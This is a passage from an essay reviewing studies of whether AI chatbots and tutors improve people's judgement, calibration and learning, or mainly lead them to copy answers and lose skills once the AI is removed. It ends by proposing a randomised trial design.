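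The study also used only six questions, and the control group's older model may have been less helpful in other ways. GPT-4 Turbo is far behind current models, so the size of the benefit would probably be different today.

### Better judges or borrowed answers

If a person's answers improve after she consults an AI, she may have reasoned better or copied a better answer. Recchia and colleagues' results mostly suggest copying. In their first experiment, people were right 71% of the time after talking to the AI. The AI alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done slightly better by accepting all its guesses.

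The second experiment also shows this. In it, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers, and ten other people did the research without AI. Those ten got 73% right on average, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points compared with 4 to 6 for the people who saw the AI's answers. Two of the ten got 90% and 88% right, beating all 106 people who had the AI, while two others got 50% and 58%.

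A group of ten is too small to prove much, but we would expect this pattern if most people adopted the AI's answers, because their scores would then end up near the AI's 75%. That would help people who would have done badly alone, but it could lower the scores of those who would have done better than the AI.

A 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and suggest that, on factual questions, people may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and relied on the model when they didn't. This is a sensible strategy, but it requires people to know which of their answers to trust. It can't fix a blind spot, because someone with a blind spot thinks she knows the answer and doesn't ask. As models improve, there will also be fewer questions that people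 can answer and the models can't.

If a chatbot predicts project dates better than the manager does, copying its predictions may be reasonable. But her results would then measure the chatbot's judgement, and a better model would improve them even if her own bias stayed the same.

She can find out how much she is copying the chatbot by writing down, for each project, her own estimate, the chatbot's, and the one she finally uses. If she estimates 90 days, the chatbot estimates 120, and she settles on 114, she has moved 24 of the 30 days towards the chatbot's estimate, giving it a weight of 0.8. Once the projects finish, she can compare the weights she gave to its accurate and inaccurate estimates. If they are about the same, she has been following the chatbot without being able to tell when it is right. If she gave the accurate estimates more weight, she has added some judgement of her own.

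## Whether the benefit lasts once the AI is gone

If the manager's finish dates are accurate only when she plans with a chatbot, her own judgement hasn't improved. A study that tests people only while they have the AI would miss this.

To test whether the benefit lasts, researchers have to take the AI away and give people a new problem that invites the same bias, because they can remember the answer to an old one. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, Trattner (2026) proposes a way to do this for AI fact-checking tools. Some time must also pass before the test, or it may only show that the AI's explanation is still fresh in people's minds.

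Whether practising with an AI appears to have a lasting benefit also depends on the comparison group. In Trattner's hypothetical example, people who practised with an AI later judge 70% of new claims correctly. People who practised without one also get 70%, and people who didn't practise get 60%. The AI group learned something from practising, but no more than they would have learned without the AI.

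The two-month follow-up on conspiracy theories showed that corrected beliefs mostly stayed corrected, but it didn't test whether people became better at judging new theories.

### The follow-up problems in the BIT trial

After the main scenarios in its trial, BIT removed the chatbot Pip for everyone and set two more problems. In the first, people said how likely they were to see a film with very bad reviews. Half were told they had already bought a non-refundable £15 ticket, and half had no ticket. The second problem offered 10 gym classes a month for £50, or unlimited classes with online access for £150. Half also saw a decoy option, unlimited classes without online access for the same £150.

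BIT found no significant differences between the groups on either problem. The gym problem could hardly have shown a lasting benefit, because Pip's advice had made the earlier decoy result worse. Only the film problem was a reasonable test of whether a benefit lasted.

Compulsory advice had reduced the gap in the hotel problem by 13 percentage points, with a standard error of 4 points. If BIT had measured the effect on the film question equally precisely, the trial would have had about a 91% chance of detecting the benefit if all of it had carried over, but only about a 38% chance if half had. These chances are rough estimates because the film question used a four-point scale instead of a choice between two rooms.

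The film problem has the same flaw as the hotel one. People without a ticket would still have to pay £15 to go, so some of the gap between the two halves was sensible.

A non-significant difference doesn't show that the groups were equal. To show that, Trattner explains, researchers have to decide beforehand what difference would be too small to matter, then show that all plausible values of the difference fall within that limit. The typical participant also spent under eight minutes on the whole survey, and Pip gave advice rather than a lesson. The result is evidence against a large lasting change from a few minutes of advice, but we can't infer much from it about months of use.

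### A month of judging news

In a longer study from the MIT Media Lab, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), people judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, they first judged four items alone, then discussed the same items with a GPT-4o chatbot that could search the web, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items without the chatbot.

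| Comparison | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| With the chatbot, compared with just before | +21 points on average |
| New items straight after the chatbot, week 4 compared with week 0 | −15.3 points |
| Items at the start of a session, week 4 compared with week 0 | −6.8 points (95% interval −15.3 to +1.7) |

The last row is the best evidence about lasting change, because people had not used the study's chatbot for two weeks. It is compatible with anything from a serious decline to a slight improvement. The drop straight after using the chatbot is clearer, and came almost entirely from fake items. But people seem to have partly recovered between sessions, so Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or tiredness contributed to the drop.

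Everyone in the study used the chatbot, so there was no comparison group. People who judged news alone for a month might also have done worse by the end, because they were bored or because the later items were harder. The analysis covers only 67 of the 105 people recruited, after 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded 10 for failing attention checks. The study gives no sign that people learned to spot fake news, but it can't show that the chatbot made them worse at it.

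The chatbot was told to persuade people of the right answer, not to teach them. Even so, 18 of the 67 went from doubting the chatbot to crediting it with teaching them, though the group as a whole did not improve.

The researchers also used an LLM to label what the chatbot did in each conversation. People whose chatbot asked more guiding questions did slightly worse on fake items during the conversation but better on them later, when working alone (a correlation of 0.29). Giving the answer immediately was correlated with lower accuracy at the start of sessions (−0.31). MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* argues from this that chatbots meant to help people learn should guide them through questions and step-by-step evaluation, even though this may be less efficient.

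That advice is plausible, but these correlations only weakly support it. The chatbot responded to what people wrote, so it may have given the answer immediately to people who had just made a mistake. Immediate answers would then be correlated with low accuracy without causing it. The researchers also checked many strategies, so some of the correlations could be due to chance.

When the chatbot asked people how confident they were, their accuracy afterwards tended to be worse (−0.42). The same was true when it played devil's advocate (−0.24), though it did this too rarely for that figure to be reliable.

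### Trials in which people did better on their own

The most relevant success concerns calibration. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices looked at images of white blood cells and estimated the probability that each was a "blast", an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They saw the right answer after judging each of the first 100 cells, and an AI's prediction after judging each of the next 100. They then took a final test with no AI and no feedback.

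Three groups saw predictions from the same AI, which was right about 94% of the time. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were more cautious than its accuracy justified. Another saw corrected probabilities, mostly close to 0% or 100%. The third saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

Calibration improved in the group that saw the cautious probabilities and barely changed in the other two. The improved group's calibration error fell by about a third, from 0.063 to 0.041. Under the researchers' model, and ignoring a small general lean towards one answer, a typical "90%" from this group meant about a 65% chance of being right before using the AI and 77% afterwards.

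People in the successful group became more cautious about every cell rather than learning which ones were hard, much as the manager could improve her Brier score by lowering every number. The cautious AI helped because the novices were overconfident. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence moves towards an AI's, which can make their calibration better or worse depending on where they start. The same cautious display would probably have harmed the intelligence analysts who were already underconfident. The final test also came in the same session, so nobody knows whether the improvement lasted until the next day.

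Mahjabin and Baten measured a gain in intellectual humility after a conversation of only about 12 minutes, and it had not faded two weeks later. During the conversation, people explained the concept in their own words, applied it to situations, and then came up with their own examples.

Immediately after the conversation, 14.5% of people had improved by more than measurement error would explain, compared with 4.5% of those who had discussed something else. These figures come from self-ratings, not a test of reasoning.

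Research on writing tests whether AI help has to make people lazy, although writing isn't a bias. In *Coach not crutch* (2025), Lira, Rogers and colleagues gave 2,238 people a short lesson on clear writing. Some then practised rewriting a cover letter with an AI tool, some practised alone, and some didn't practise. People who had used the AI typed much less, but later wrote better letters without it than people who had practised alone (d = 0.38). The advantage was about the same a day later. In another experiment, practising with the AI improved unaided writing slightly more than feedback from professional editors did.

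Tutoring can help too. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils in UK secondary schools, in which those tutored by Google's LearnLM were 5.5 percentage points more likely to solve a new problem than those with a human tutor. But human tutors supervised every message the AI sent, so the trial did not test AI alone.

Nobody seems to have run a comparable trial on everyday reasoning errors. In *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a tutor that asks for evidence, questions hidden assumptions and does not concede to bad arguments. Twenty people tried it and rated it above ordinary chatbots, but the researchers did not test whether they could later spot fallacies by themselves.

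### What might make an effect last

A common explanation for whether the benefit lasts is that people learn when they attempt a problem themselves, but not when the AI does it for them. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) gives some of the best evidence that AI help can leave people worse off. In the paper's second experiment, 585 people worked through fraction problems, some with GPT-5 available. The researchers then removed the AI without warning. On the last three problems, people who had been given the AI got 71% right, compared with 77% for the others.

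Most of the loss was among people who said they had mainly asked for answers. They got 65% right, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints and 89% for those who hadn't used the AI. But people chose how to use it, and Liu and colleagues say that choice didn't necessarily cause the differences. The groups had done about equally well on a pretest, but it had only easy problems, and people who could already do the hard ones would have had less reason to ask for answers.

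*Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes a randomised experiment by Bastani and colleagues that gives some support to the same explanation. Among its 994 students, those who practised with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor later scored 17% lower without it than students who had never had it. A second tutor, which made students explain their reasoning before it revealed answers, avoided much of this loss. However, the second tutor also raised scores during practice by 127%, compared with 48% for the ordinary one. It evidently gave better help, so making students think first may not be the only reason the loss was smaller.

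In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), researchers varied how much AI help with logic puzzles cost. People's later unaided scores rose by 1.95 in the group without AI, 1.66 in the group where help was expensive, and 1.32 in the group where it was cheap. This order is consistent with AI help reducing how much people learn, but the differences could be due to chance.

Other studies found no lasting harm or benefit. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), students with earlier access to an AI did better on homework about mathematical proofs, but not significantly better or worse on an exam without it. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports a similar result for a game, though people who explained their thinking to the AI tended to play better alone later. Those people may already have been better or keener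 players.

Attempting the problem first isn't always enough for people to learn, and they can sometimes learn without it. In the blood-cell experiment, all three groups made their own judgement before seeing the AI's, but only one became better calibrated. Lira and colleagues found that people who only read a letter the AI had improved learned as much as those who practised with the tool. A good letter shows how to apply the lesson, but being told "choose the library" doesn't teach anyone to recognise the next sunk cost. An AI's worked explanation might, but we can't tell from the writing experiments.

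Personal feedback looks promising. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, some learners saw messages between fraction exercises describing how much help they had requested and what this meant for their learning. The messages roughly halved the odds that learners would ask for a complete answer. They also raised the odds of a right answer on the unaided test by about half, which would turn a 50% chance of getting a question right into a 60% chance. Offering points for using less help had neither effect.

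The researchers assigned these messages at random, so the messages probably caused the benefit. But they also asked learners to reflect on their understanding, and they were about how learners used the AI, not errors in their reasoning. A message such as "your 90% claims come true 76% of the time" might work differently.

*Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025), another trial, separates feedback from practice more cleanly. Novice counsellors practised with AI-simulated patients, either with or without AI feedback, and those who received feedback showed more empathy by the end. Both groups used AI, so the trial can't show how either compares with ordinary training. The older debiasing games, whose effects lasted 8 to 12 weeks, combined practice with feedback.

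### A trial that could settle the matter

Trattner proposes four groups: one uses an AI that answers first, one uses an AI that shows evidence and waits for the person's judgement, one practises without AI, and one doesn't practise. A trial about blind spots could adapt these and add two more to test personal feedback.

| Group | What people do in each session |
|---|---|
| AI first | Read the AI's answer and explanation, then answer |
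| Person first | Answer with reasons, then read the same answer and explanation |
| Person first, with personal feedback | Do the same, then read a report on their own errors so far |
| Person first, with general feedback | Do the same, then read an equally long report on common errors |
| Practice without AI | Solve the same problems, then see the correct answers |
| No practice | Spend the same time on something unrelated |

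Comparing the first two groups would show whether attempting the problem first matters. Comparing the two kinds of feedback would show whether learning about one's own errors in particular helps, as people hope when they give a chatbot their old work.

Four weekly sessions would be closer to normal use than one short survey. Everyone would take a test without AI two weeks after the last session, and another after three months. The tests would use new problems, some in unfamiliar settings. For example, someone who had practised on hotel bookings might have to decide whether to abandon a half-finished training course. In other problems, continuing would be the right choice, to identify people who had only learned to distrust anything already paid for.

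The main outcome would be the share of right answers. People would also state how likely each answer was to be right, so that researchers could calculate Brier scores and overconfidence separately. A randomly chosen part of each group would take an extra test with the AI available, which would show how much of the benefit depends on having it.

Suppose each test has ten problems, people get about half of them right, and each person's answers have a correlation of 0.2 with each other. About 480 people per group would have to finish to give the trial an 80% chance of showing that two equally effective methods are within 5 points of each other. That many people would also be enough to detect a real 5-point difference. If a fifth of people drop out, the researchers would need to recruit 600 per group, or 3,600 in all, which is fewer than BIT recruited. Trattner recommends simulating the whole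 trial before choosing a sample size, because the result also depends on how much the problems differ from one another.

The analysis should include everyone the researchers originally assigned and estimate how much the results would change if those who dropped out had done badly. Otherwise, uneven dropout could distort the comparison, as it may have done in the BIT trial.

A trial could present its final problem as part of ordinary work or study, without mentioning the trial, like the racing case at HEC Paris. People who know they are being tested for bias may look for it, but nothing reminds the manager to do so when she writes her next plan.
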